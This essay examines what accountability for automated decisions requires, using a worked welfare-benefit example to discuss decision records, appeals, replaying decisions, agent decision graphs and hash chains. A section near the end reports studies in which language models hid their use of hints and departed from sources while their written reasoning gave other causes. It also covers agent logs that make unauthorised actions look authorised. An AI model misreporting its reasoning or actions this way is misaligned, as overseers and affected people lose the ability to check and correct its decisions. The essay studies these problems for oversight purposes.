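# Reconstructable Records and Enforceable Reconsideration: What Accountability for Automated Decisions Requires

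## What it means to hold an automated decision to account

An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or mainly by software. Public bodies use them in welfare, housing and immigration, and companies use them to grant credit, screen job applicants and close accounts. When the result is wrong, the person affected may want to find out how the organisation reached it, and will usually want it changed. The first depends on what record the organisation kept, and the second on whether anybody has the power to overrule the organisation. It is an open question whether accountability requires both the record and the power to overrule, or whether one of them, or something else entirely, would be enough.

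Definitions of an automated decision differ in how much human involvement they allow. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, include any decision that a person bases even partly on a machine's output. Data protection law mostly concerns the narrower class of "solely automated" decisions. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on these decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk who reopens the file is presumably meaningfully involved and one who clicks "confirm" on every refusal presumably is not, but many real arrangements fall somewhere between.

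A machine's output may not even count as a decision in law. Paul Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), a survey of how administrative law copes with automation, cites the Australian tax case *Pintarich* (2018). Most of the judges found that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision" because no one had gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion.

### The three bodies of law

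Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. In the UK, as the Institute for Government explains, a court can overturn a public body's decision because the process was unfair (for example, the decision-maker was biased or never gave the person a chance to make representations), the decision breached human rights, or it was irrational. Irrationality is very hard to establish, and courts seldom find it.

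Constitutional due process is the American guarantee that the state will not take away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a landmark welfare case brought by New York City residents who received public aid, the US Supreme Court held that the authorities must hold an evidentiary hearing before they stop a claimant's payments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Goldberg v. Kelly 397 U.S. 254 (1970)*, the claimant must also get timely notice of the reasons and a chance to present evidence, and an impartial decider must give reasons and identify the evidence behind them. Later courts have often decided how much procedure is required by weighing the factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). These factors, summarised in EBSCO's *Procedural due process*, include the private interest at stake and the risk of error.

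Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. An organisation relying on an exception must provide safeguards. The UK's 2025 Act now names four: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome.

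Administrative law and due process bind the state, while the GDPR also binds private companies. If a delivery platform blocks a courier's account, the courier can therefore rely only on the GDPR, unless another statute or a contract provides a remedy.

### Account, questioning, judgment, consequence

People use "accountability" to mean almost any good quality in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on algorithms, including Cobbe and colleagues, have since adopted this definition.

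So accountability has four parts: an account, questioning, judgment and consequence. Scholars have disputed whether the last is necessary, since some would call a relationship accountable after reporting and debate alone. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if none are ever imposed, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He also does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability, because an agency can publish everything it has without any particular forum ever examining it.

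Bovens defines consequences broadly, to include fines, damages, a minister's resignation, ruinous publicity, and a forum's power to block or amend the decision itself. The forum need not impose the consequence. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still count as a forum if a parliament will put pressure on the agency. An agency that wrongly stops a thousand benefits and loses its chief executive as a result has been accountable in Bovens's sense, even if no claimant gets the money back. His definition also requires the agency to explain itself, but not that anyone be able to check the explanation.

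### The two requirements

The two requirements at issue are stricter than that definition.

*Independent reconstruction* sets a stricter standard for the account and the questioning. The decider must keep a record that lets someone outside its control work out how it reached the decision without taking its word for it. The record holds the inputs, the rule or model, the settings, what any humans did, the outcome and the grounds. Cobbe and colleagues want records of the whole process, from commissioning the system onwards, whereas *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes a single record, made when the decision is issued, from which a reader can understand the decision.

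Reasons alone do not meet this requirement. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a person who is told "your risk score was 0.73". She has an explanation but cannot verify the score, test what would have changed it or present evidence against it.

*Enforceable reconsideration* sets stricter requirements for the judgment and the consequence. The person affected must have the right to start the procedure, the reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, and the decider must obey the ruling. Three kinds of procedure might qualify, and they serve quite different purposes.

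- **Internal reconsideration**: the organisation looks again at its own decision. Human intervention under data protection law is a version of this. The reviewer, according to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a set of guidelines on the GDPR, must have the authority and the ability to change the decision, and should examine all the relevant data, including whatever the person adds.
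- **Merits review**: somebody other than the original decider considers the facts, law and policy afresh and reaches what the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) calls the "correct and preferable" decision. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal does this for decisions under more than 400 federal Acts and instruments, welfare payments included. It can confirm the decision, change it or make a new one, though in some cases the person must go through internal review first.
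- **Judicial review**: a court checks whether a public body decided lawfully. In England and Wales, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* puts it in plain terms, the judge will not substitute the "correct" decision, and the body may be free to make the same one again by lawful means.

Judicial review also depends heavily on the record. Daly points out that the court works from the information the decision-maker had at the time, which may leave out most of what matters about the software. In Canada, software approves simple visa applications for eligibility and passes complex ones to officers. Officers who know this might come to treat every file they receive as suspect, and a judge would find no sign of it in the record.

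### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

Arguments for better records and better appeals often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Independent reconstruction is *necessary* if no decider is accountable without it. Enforceable reconsideration is necessary if the same is true of it, and either feature could be necessary without the other. One genuine case of accountability without a feature is enough to show that the feature is not necessary. The two are *sufficient* together if a decider who provides both is accountable whatever else is missing. One decider who provides both and is still not accountable would refute that claim. Calling them *useful* means only that they make accountability more likely, cheaper or more accurate. No single case can refute that claim, and supporting it requires comparing many cases.

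Stewart's data show how easily the claims can be confused. He coded 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, from 2012 to 2025, by how much evidence the challengers had obtained. In the finished cases, challengers with some access succeeded in 101 of 109, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection effects and makes no causal claim, though the figures could be read as strong support for usefulness. He was also the only coder.

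The same figures suggest that a challenge can succeed without a reconstructable record. In 56 of the successful cases, the challengers had only partial access. They had the system's outputs, or could infer a pattern from aggregate data, but lacked the inputs or the logic. Nobody could have reconstructed an individual decision from that. In one such case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup by showing from the pattern of results that its hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. However, Stewart counts as a success a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, an injunction or a regulator's formal finding. These are consequences in Bovens's sense, but a person could be on the winning side of one without getting the original decision reversed.

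In six cases in the set, challengers to online platforms had full access to the evidence but still lost, because a US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability. Evidence is therefore not sufficient by itself. These cases do not show whether evidence together with enforceable reconsideration would be sufficient, because the law prevented the courts from ruling against the platforms.

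### One wrong decision, four situations

Suppose a welfare agency's software gives every claimant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agency stops the benefit of anyone who scores above 0.70. One claimant's payments stop because she scores 0.71, but the software has counted one of her payslips twice. With the payslip counted once, her score would be 0.58. The agency's letter accurately states her score and the threshold but doesn't mention payslips.

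| Independent reconstruction | Enforceable reconsideration | What a wronged person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Find the error, prove it and have the outcome changed |
| Yes | No | Find and prove the error, then ask, complain or publicise |
| No | Yes | Argue the case afresh, perhaps winning without learning what went wrong |
| No | No | Ask the organisation to think again |

When there is both a reconstructable record and enforceable reconsideration, the claimant's adviser obtains the record, notices the same payslip under two entries, deletes one and re-runs the scoring rule with the same settings, which gives a score of 0.58. A tribunal orders the agency to restart the benefit and pay the arrears. The agency has also learned of a fault that may be affecting other people, although the tribunal's order doesn't require it to look for them.

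**Record only.** The adviser gets to 0.58 by the same steps, but the claimant can't make the agency act on the result. She can send the calculation to the agency or to a newspaper. The agency may correct the error, or it may agree that the payslip appears twice and still leave the benefit stopped. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. By that definition she can contest the decision, even though the agency has no duty to meet her demand.

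Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), call her position answerability. They argue that a record on its own "provides answerability, not accountability", because accountability requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence. They focus on the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where they want a named person on the record of every consequential decision, though they write that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing. They extend the proposal to banks, hospitals and ministries that use those systems.

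The argument is conceptual and draws on Bovens; the authors do not test it on cases. Three of them disclose that they work on decision-review tools, which gives them a stake in the general proposal. Still, anyone who accepts Bovens's definition of accountability has to accept that a record is not sufficient for it. The argument does not establish that reversing the decision is necessary, because the consequences the authors would accept include sanctions and institutional change as well as correction. For example, a fine on the agency would satisfy them even though the claimant would not benefit.

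**Reversal only.** Here the tribunal can overrule the agency, but nobody can explain where the 0.71 score came from. *Reviewing the merits of a case*, from Australia's Merit Protection Commissioner, explains that a merits reviewer can often consider evidence the original decision-maker didn't have. If the law makes the claimant's entitlement depend on her income, the tribunal can use her payslips and bank statements to find that she qualifies, and ignore the score. She gets her money, but nobody discovers the double-counting, so the software may stop her benefit again next month.

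If the regulations make the score itself the test, her position is worse. The tribunal would have to work out what her score should have been, and it cannot arrive at 0.58 without the inputs and the scoring rule. How well reversal works without a record therefore depends on whether the legal question has an answer independent of the software.

A court on judicial review might still help her by quashing the decision for lack of adequate reasons. Daly describes *Barre*, a 2022 Canadian case in which a tribunal had stripped two people of refugee status based on photo comparisons. They objected that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mostly because the tribunal had not adequately explained its refusal to investigate this. The judge did not need to know how the software worked. But a court that quashed the benefit decision would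 normally send it back to the agency, whose software would again count the payslip twice and produce 0.71 unless someone there found the mistake.

If there is neither a reconstructable record nor enforceable reconsideration, the claimant has a letter with two numbers on it. She can telephone, or write and guess at what might have gone wrong. The agency may reconsider out of decency or fear of embarrassment, but she cannot make it do so. The agency might still be accountable to somebody else. A legislative committee that noticed a jump in stopped benefits could summon the agency's head, reject the explanation and cut the budget. That would meet every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but it would not change the claimant's situation.

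## What the record of a decision must contain

The claimant's adviser could trace the 0.71 score to a duplicated payslip only because the agency had kept both entries, the scoring rule and the settings. An agency has to choose what to keep before it knows which decisions people will dispute. Cobbe and colleagues offer a method for choosing, and *Record Sufficiency*, by the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes, lists questions that a reader must be able to answer from the record of a single decision.

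### Reviewability, from purchase to audit

Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if the organisation's records let others assess how it works and how it reached particular decisions. They take the idea from English administrative law, which focuses on how a public body reached its decision. Their framework has four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation.

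During commissioning, the organisation decides what the system is for, assesses its likely effects and buys whatever it cannot build. It should keep the stated aim and justification, relevant minutes and consultants' reports, any impact assessment and the changes it led to, and the contracts. The contracts can determine whether anyone can inspect the system. In one Australian case, an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies because the software was a supplier's protected intellectual property. An agency that wants to avoid this has to negotiate a right of inspection before it signs.

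Developers then collect data, clean it, and train and test a model. They often have to use something measurable as a stand-in for what they care about, such as a student's grade average for success at school. Cobbe and colleagues want them to record which stand-ins they chose and why, where the data came from, which methods they tried and discarded, and how they defined success in testing. That definition can decide whether a system counts as fair. Among US defendants who did not reoffend, one prediction model rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice no model can satisfy both standards, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers adopted.

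Once the system is in use, the agency should log each case's inputs and outputs, the software version, the time, anything a clerk typed in by hand, and what the screen showed to whoever made the final decision. It should also record what followed, including how it notified the claimant. These records need to show what staff and software actually did, because everyday practice tends to drift from the manual. For the investigation stage, the agency should keep its audit findings, a record of any resulting repairs, and a note of what it disclosed to whom. An investigator could then tell whether an audit had already found the payslip fault and nobody had fixed it.

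Much technical research has the narrower aim of explaining which inputs moved a model's score and by how much. In the benefit case, a perfect explanation of that kind would correctly show that the income figure pushed the score over 0.70, but it would not help her. The model handled the numbers it received as its designers intended, and the fault lay in the step that loaded her payslips. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose, its designers' assumptions or the way people use it. They also object to making people responsible for understanding models that they have little real choice about.

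The duplicate may not have originated at the agency. Suppose the payslips came from a payroll company through the tax authority, and one of those two bodies sent the same payslip twice. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose a trail that follows data from one organisation to the next, showing who supplied it, what they did to it and where it went. Without such a trail, an investigator could find the duplicate and still not know who was responsible for it.

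Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will judge it, but they leave the format of the records to future work. They do not want organisations to record everything. Indiscriminate logs are expensive to store, expose personal data and can overwhelm a reviewer with detail.

### Ten questions for a single record

Brandes proposes a format for one class of record. Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and supports four uses by someone who has nothing else to go on except the sources it refers to. That person must be able to explain the outcome, identify the limits on what anyone may rely on it for, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it.

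Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses with a removal test. If a record answers all but one of the questions, at least one of the uses should fail. The questions follow, with invented answers for the stopped benefit.

| Question | Needed to | Answer in the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was claimed, and by whom? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The agency's software rated the claimant too high a risk to go on paying |
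| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | A score only estimates risk, and no officer had checked her income |
| 3. On what material? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Every payslip entry the software counted, including two with the same employer, date and amount |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Scoring software, version 3.2, on the authority of the head of payments |
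| 5. Under which rule, applied how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Stop payment above 0.70; she scored 0.71 |
| 6. What resulted, where and for how long? | All four | This benefit stopped from 1 March until a new assessment |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound | That she committed fraud, or that she is ineligible for other benefits |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The payslip entries are correct, and the threshold is still in force |
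| 9. Can anyone re-derive it? | Re-derive | Yes, from the listed entries, the scoring rule and the stored settings |
| 10. On what grounds, and where, can she challenge it? | Challenge | Wrong data or wrong rule; to the tribunal, within 30 days |

The third answer reveals the error. The seventh protects her from a housing office that might otherwise take a stopped benefit as proof of fraud. The value of the tenth depends on the law. If claimants had no right of appeal, an agency could truthfully write "nowhere", and its record would be no worse for it.

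Question 2 is hard to apply to an automated threshold. Brandes restricts the proposal to unsettled claims, which neither inspection nor the mechanical application of an agreed rule can decide, and thinks an ordinary event log is enough for the rest. The agency's software applies its threshold mechanically, but so does one of Brandes's own examples, a rule that automatically flags changes to registered clinical trials. That example qualifies as unsettled partly because a trial's sponsor may dispute the choice of rule, and the claimant could likewise dispute the choice of 0.70. The paper's worked examples all concern objects (a label in a dataset, a photograph, a trial registration), so applying the questions to a person's benefit goes beyond what Brandes tried.

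### Filled in, usable, true, right

A record can have all ten boxes filled and still be useless. *Record Sufficiency* separates four properties that people tend to run together:

- **Conformance**: a program can confirm that the record has the required structure, that its fields are not empty and that its parts agree with one another.
- **Adequacy**: the answers are specific enough for a reader to use. "Income data" in the third row would conform, but nobody could find a duplicate payslip in it.
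- **Fidelity**: what the record contains about the decision is true.
- **Merits**: the decision was right.

A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it records does not have to be right. In the benefit case, the adviser was able to find the mistake because the record of the wrong decision was true and specific.

Fidelity is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can do it from the record alone. Suppose someone at the agency had altered the second payslip entry so that it appeared to come from another employer. Re-running the rule would still give 0.71, and the adviser would see nothing wrong. Only an outside source, such as the employers' payroll files, would expose the change.

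People do tamper with records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people, recruited online, who work with algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said employees had tried to evade or push back against record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. A survey like this can't measure how common manipulation is, but one such account is reason enough not to assume a record is accurate because it looks orderly.

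### What a program can catch

Brandes tested which defects in decision records automatic checks can catch. He used a schema from an earlier project of his, a machine-readable template of the fields a record must have. He wrote three synthetic records and made 164 altered copies, each with a single defect. Schema validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which he had emptied a field that answered one of the ten questions (60 copies), deleted a field required for that type of decision (23), or broken a link between two parts of the record, for instance by citing evidence it did not list (30). Three further checks, which he wrote to detect these defects, caught all 113.

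As Brandes acknowledges, these numbers are less impressive than they look, because he wrote the schema, the records, the checks and the defects, and designed the 113 to be valid under the schema. The numbers illustrate what validation misses, but they aren't a detection rate for real records.

The individual cases are more persuasive, since one counterexample refutes the idea that a valid record must be a good one. Brandes blanked everything the schema allowed him to blank, including all 19 fields that carry the answers to the ten questions, and the record still validated. He also rewrote a record so that a disputed decision looked unanimous, and it passed every check. A truthful record of a decision that misapplied its own rule also passed, although a reader who applied the rule to the listed evidence would have found the mistake. Even the five example records that came with the schema were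 boilerplate, with the same route of challenge for a disputed label as for a piece of software.

### Four billion statements of reasons

Real records provide a better test, and the EU collects them. Under Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts content must send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their posts or accounts. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, and the ways to seek redress. Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to submit these statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them on 16 November 2026.

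The database format has 35 fields. Brandes matched them to the ten questions and found that they covered four in full: the material, who decided, the rule, and the result. They partly covered the original claim and the limits of the result. No field covered why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. Platforms must tell the affected user about redress, but the public copy has no field for it.

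He then drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, taking the platforms in a random order and, in most cases, the first statement listed for 2 November 2026. A language model graded them and he checked the grades. All 25 made clear who had decided and what the restriction was. Only 7 identified what about the item broke the rule. The other 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. In one of the better statements, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use. Another platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". None of the 25 addressed re-derivation.

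No independent person repeated the grading, and the result depends heavily on how strictly the statements are read. A stricter test of what counts as a specific reason, adopted partway through the coding, reduces the count from 7 to 1. Brandes reports both figures but treats 7 as primary because he had written down the more generous rule first. Because 23 of the statements come from a single day, neither figure is an estimate for the whole database.

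Larger studies support the same conclusion, though. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, review earlier work which found that nearly half of the platforms analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category, and that over 99.8% of statements cited the platform's own terms and conditions rather than a law. They think the format is partly to blame. A platform must choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of its terms. Age restrictions appear under both that catch-all and the protection of minors. Since every breach of a specific rule in the terms is also a breach of the terms, a platform can choose the vaguer description without saying anything false. Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to sort platforms' terms into the categories, but only about 30% of its assignments matched a human reader's,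 so they base their argument mainly on the published format.

### How a decision arose and why it stands

A list of payslips and a score shows how the software got its result, but not why the agency was entitled to stop the benefit. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) calls an account of why a decision is good a justification, and such an account need not describe how anyone reached the decision.

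In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that people who are refused credit need a justification above all. The usual technical tools might show an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that the lender would have approved someone aged 50. In earlier studies, people were unsure how to interpret such output. People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, rather than a list of the neurons that fired, and Górski would hold a bank to the same standard.

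This is a good argument about what to put in a letter to the applicant, but a poor guide to what the lender should keep on record. Someone can write a plausible justification afterwards for a decision that software made on different grounds. Even an honest justification can hide an error. The benefit agency might write that the regulations stop payment above a certain income, and that the claimant's recorded income was above it. That reasoning is valid, but it doesn't show that the recorded income included a duplicated payslip. To find that error, the adviser needs the explanation of how the software reached its decision.

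*Record Sufficiency* calls for a record to include the evidence, which concerns how the decision arose, and the rule and the authority, which concern why it stands. It also calls for the decider to make the record when issuing the decision, because a reader can't tell an accurate account written later from a rationalisation. In administrative law, reasons given late are similarly suspect.

### What AI agents add

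The benefit software applies one fixed rule, but an AI agent may take a different route each time it looks for information, calls on other software and then recommends or takes an action. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a purchasing agent that could not be told apart if only the output were kept, because both end in "APPROVE". In one, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid policy, gets an answer from the budget system and passes its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget system times out and the approval comes from an informal override.

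Their solution is a *decision graph*, a network in which every item of evidence, rule, tool call, person and action is a node, and each link has a type such as "uses", "produces" or "authorizes". A reviewer starts at the final action and follows the links backwards. A decision counts as reconstructable only if the links lead back to the matter decided, some evidence, a rule or piece of knowledge, an agent or tool call, an authorised actor and the source of that actor's authority. The graph must also record the outcome or note that it is still pending, and the whole path must meet declared conditions on matters such as timing and versions.

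The graph keeps an agent's recommendation separate from the act that carries it out, so nobody can file the agent's output as an officer's decision. It also records whether a rule was in force separately from whether it applied, since a valid rule for small purchases may not cover a large one. Ordinary logs tend to hold only part of this information. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, agent traces cover tool calls well but authorisation poorly, while workflow logs cover tool calls poorly and authorisation only partly.

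A log can also make an action look authorised when it wasn't. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, construct a case in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed something in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and attachment. The log establishes only that somebody's account clicked a button. Zhao and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that a log written only by the agent and its operators cannot establish that every action met the firm's policy, because they could have left an action out. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) would attach such warnings to the record itself. Its sample entry for a signed approval carries a note that this does not establish actual authorisation.

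Pang and colleagues built their graphs from public logs of business processes, including 5,000 travel-permit cases. Those logs contained no AI prompts or grants of authority, so the researchers added the missing fields themselves. The tests therefore show that software can build and search such graphs, but not whether real agents produce enough data to fill them.

One of their experiments shows a limit of the graph. The researchers planted 300 changes in 30 cases. Nobody could properly classify 90 of those changes without knowing more about the tools the agent had used. A program given only the graph passed all 90 as harmless. When it also had a record of the tools' state, it flagged 60, and with the results of verification checks it flagged all 90. The experiment did not test the most serious category, breaches of a mandatory rule. In a benefit office, an agent that asked for payslips again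 after a timeout might load the same one twice. Unless somebody had recorded the timeout, the adviser could find the duplicate but not the reason for it.

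## How an outsider can reconstruct a decision

Even if a record contains the answers to all ten of Brandes's questions, someone outside the agency still has to use it to reach a finding that a tribunal would accept. When possible, the most convincing way to do that is to run the decision again.

### Re-running the benefit decision

The claimant's adviser starts by establishing four things as they stood on 1 March, when the benefit stopped. The inputs are the payslip entries the software counted that day, even if the agency's database has since changed. The software is version 3.2 and the code libraries it relied on, because the same program can behave differently when a library changes. The settings include the 0.70 threshold. The last is a record of any human actions, such as a figure a clerk typed in by hand.

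The adviser then runs the software without correcting anything, which should give 0.71. Without this step, a result of 0.58 after deleting the duplicate payslip would prove little, because a different version of the software might give 0.58 with both payslips included. Once the uncorrected run has reproduced 0.71, the adviser removes the duplicate, changes nothing else and runs the software again. The score drops to 0.58, and only the removed payslip can explain the change.

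If the uncorrected run gives 0.66 instead, something in the reconstruction differs from the original, and the adviser has to find it before going further. Pang and colleagues, who designed their decision graphs for this kind of replay, sort differences by source. The evidence, the rules, the model's configuration or an outside tool's output may have changed. Someone may have deliberately revised the process, or the difference may be due to chance. The adviser can restore one possible source at a time to its original state until the score returns to 0.71. Some differences don't matter. Two runs that fetch the same evidence in a different order count as equivalent if the rules, the authority and the outcome also match. When there is too little evidence to classify a difference, Pang and colleagues label it "unresolved" instead of assuming it is harmless.

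### Lost inputs, changed models and chance

Exact replay often fails because the original inputs no longer exist. Many databases keep only the current value of each item. If the tax authority removes the duplicate payslip in April, a replay in May will give 0.58, and the adviser will have no proof that the software ever produced a different result. When scores depend on one another, as in the Houston teachers' case, replaying one person's score requires everyone's data.

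The model may also be gone. Some systems update themselves after every case, so the version that scored the claimant may have existed for only a few minutes. Others use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can update or withdraw it, and the agency has no copy.

Randomness can also make a decision impossible to reconstruct. The US Diversity Visa Lottery offers about 50,000 immigrants a year the chance of permanent residence. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article on designing software that outsiders can check, points out that the lottery's software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw and get the same winners. A dishonest official could have rerun it until a favoured applicant won, and the result would have looked as legitimate as any other.

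The proposed remedy is to generate all the random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed, and to record it so that anyone with the seed can repeat the draw exactly. The seed also has to come from a source the operator doesn't control, such as a public ceremony combined with numbers that applicants choose.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, it should then give the same output every time.

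Running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the result. When the researchers used software that removes this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. An organisation that runs its own model could therefore make exact replay possible, but customers of a hosted service usually have less control. Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, and OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

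That last study also shows why steady average performance doesn't assure any one claimant of a consistent result. It had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. An agency could truthfully report stable accuracy while the results for individual people changed.

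Close cases are probably the hardest to replay. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs on several kinds of hardware. Probabilities near 0 or 1 varied little, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. If an outcome depends on whether the next word is "approve" or "refuse", close decisions will therefore be the least repeatable, and people may well dispute those most often.

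When exact replay is impossible, the adviser can try approximate replay, which means running the same case many times and counting the results. Suppose a language model refuses the claimant's benefit in 640 of 1,000 runs, but in only 30 of 1,000 when the duplicate payslip is removed. That is good evidence that the payslip mattered. But these runs don't reproduce the one that decided her case, or show whether the agency ran the case once or repeatedly until it got a refusal. If the original model is no longer available and the adviser has to use a similar one, the evidence is weaker, because nobody can now measure how similar the two are.

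### When the stated reasoning is not the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Several studies suggest that it would be a mistake for an agency to file this text as the reconstruction of a decision.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test of whether models admit to using a hint in the question. When a hint had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The misleading explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily an accurate one. The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

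How much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning varies widely between models and tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models to measure the share of stated steps that affected the answer. In general-purpose models, the share was below 18%. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, it was 74–88% on five of the six tasks but only 24% on medical questions. An agency that had checked its model on housing cases would therefore have little basis for trusting the model's stated reasoning on disability cases.

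A model's reasoning may look responsible even when it is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source document. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its written reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, staying faithful in 81% of cases. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but an outsider examining a single decision still can't tell from the text alone whether the stated reasoning is genuine.

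The agency should keep the model's reasoning with the rest of its output, and a reviewer should test that reasoning before relying on it. If it attributes a refusal to the claimant's income, the adviser can halve the income and rerun the case several times. If the refusal rate stays the same, income probably wasn't the reason.

An agency can also avoid the problem by using a conventional program, rather than a language model, to make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's conditions and the patient's notes into logical formulas. A conventional program then determines whether the patient qualifies, what assumptions that result required, and the smallest change that would reverse it. Anyone can repeat the program's stage exactly.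 The language model may still translate the notes incorrectly, but a reviewer can compare the formulas with the original text.

### Tracing without a re-run

If nobody can rerun the decision, an outsider can still trace it backwards from the stopped payment to the score, then to the payslip entries, and then to the file they arrived in. In the benefit case, tracing would reveal that the same payslip was listed twice. It wouldn't show that the duplicate caused the payment to stop, because the claimant might have scored above 0.70 without it.

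Tracing tends to fail when data moves to another organisation, or even to another piece of software. Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of the data after such a move.

Gaps in a log can also keep an outsider from reaching a verdict. In one example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, nobody can find the permission for an email because the server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage. They treat whether the email breached policy as undecidable, since the permission may have existed, and they treat the lost log as a separate failure.

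Outsiders may only be able to trace a language model's decision. *Record Sufficiency* allows this if the record explains why nobody can re-derive the decision. That is sensible when a person exercised judgment. For software it creates a loophole, because an agency that chose an unrepeatable model could put the same explanation in every record and still comply.

### A hash chain with three entries

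Replay and tracing are unreliable if someone has rewritten the record. A hash function helps detect this by turning any text into a short fingerprint. With a good function, it is practically impossible to change the text without changing the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so an early change alters every later fingerprint.

A toy version of the calculation multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

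| Entry | Original number | Fingerprint | Altered number | Rebuilt fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payslip, employer no. | 412 | 12 | 412 | 12 |
| 2. Payslip, employer no. | 412 | 48 | 385 | 21 |
| 3. Score, in hundredths | 71 | 15 | 71 | 34 |

For the second entry, 3 × 12 + 412 = 448, which leaves 48. Suppose an official wants to hide the duplicate and changes the second employer to number 385. The entry now gives 21, which doesn't match the 48 on file. If the official changes the 48 to 21, the third entry stops matching, because 3 × 21 + 71 = 134, which leaves 34, and the file has 15. So the official changes the 15 to 34. The new chain, 12, 21, 34, is consistent, and an adviser who receives only this version will find nothing wrong with it.

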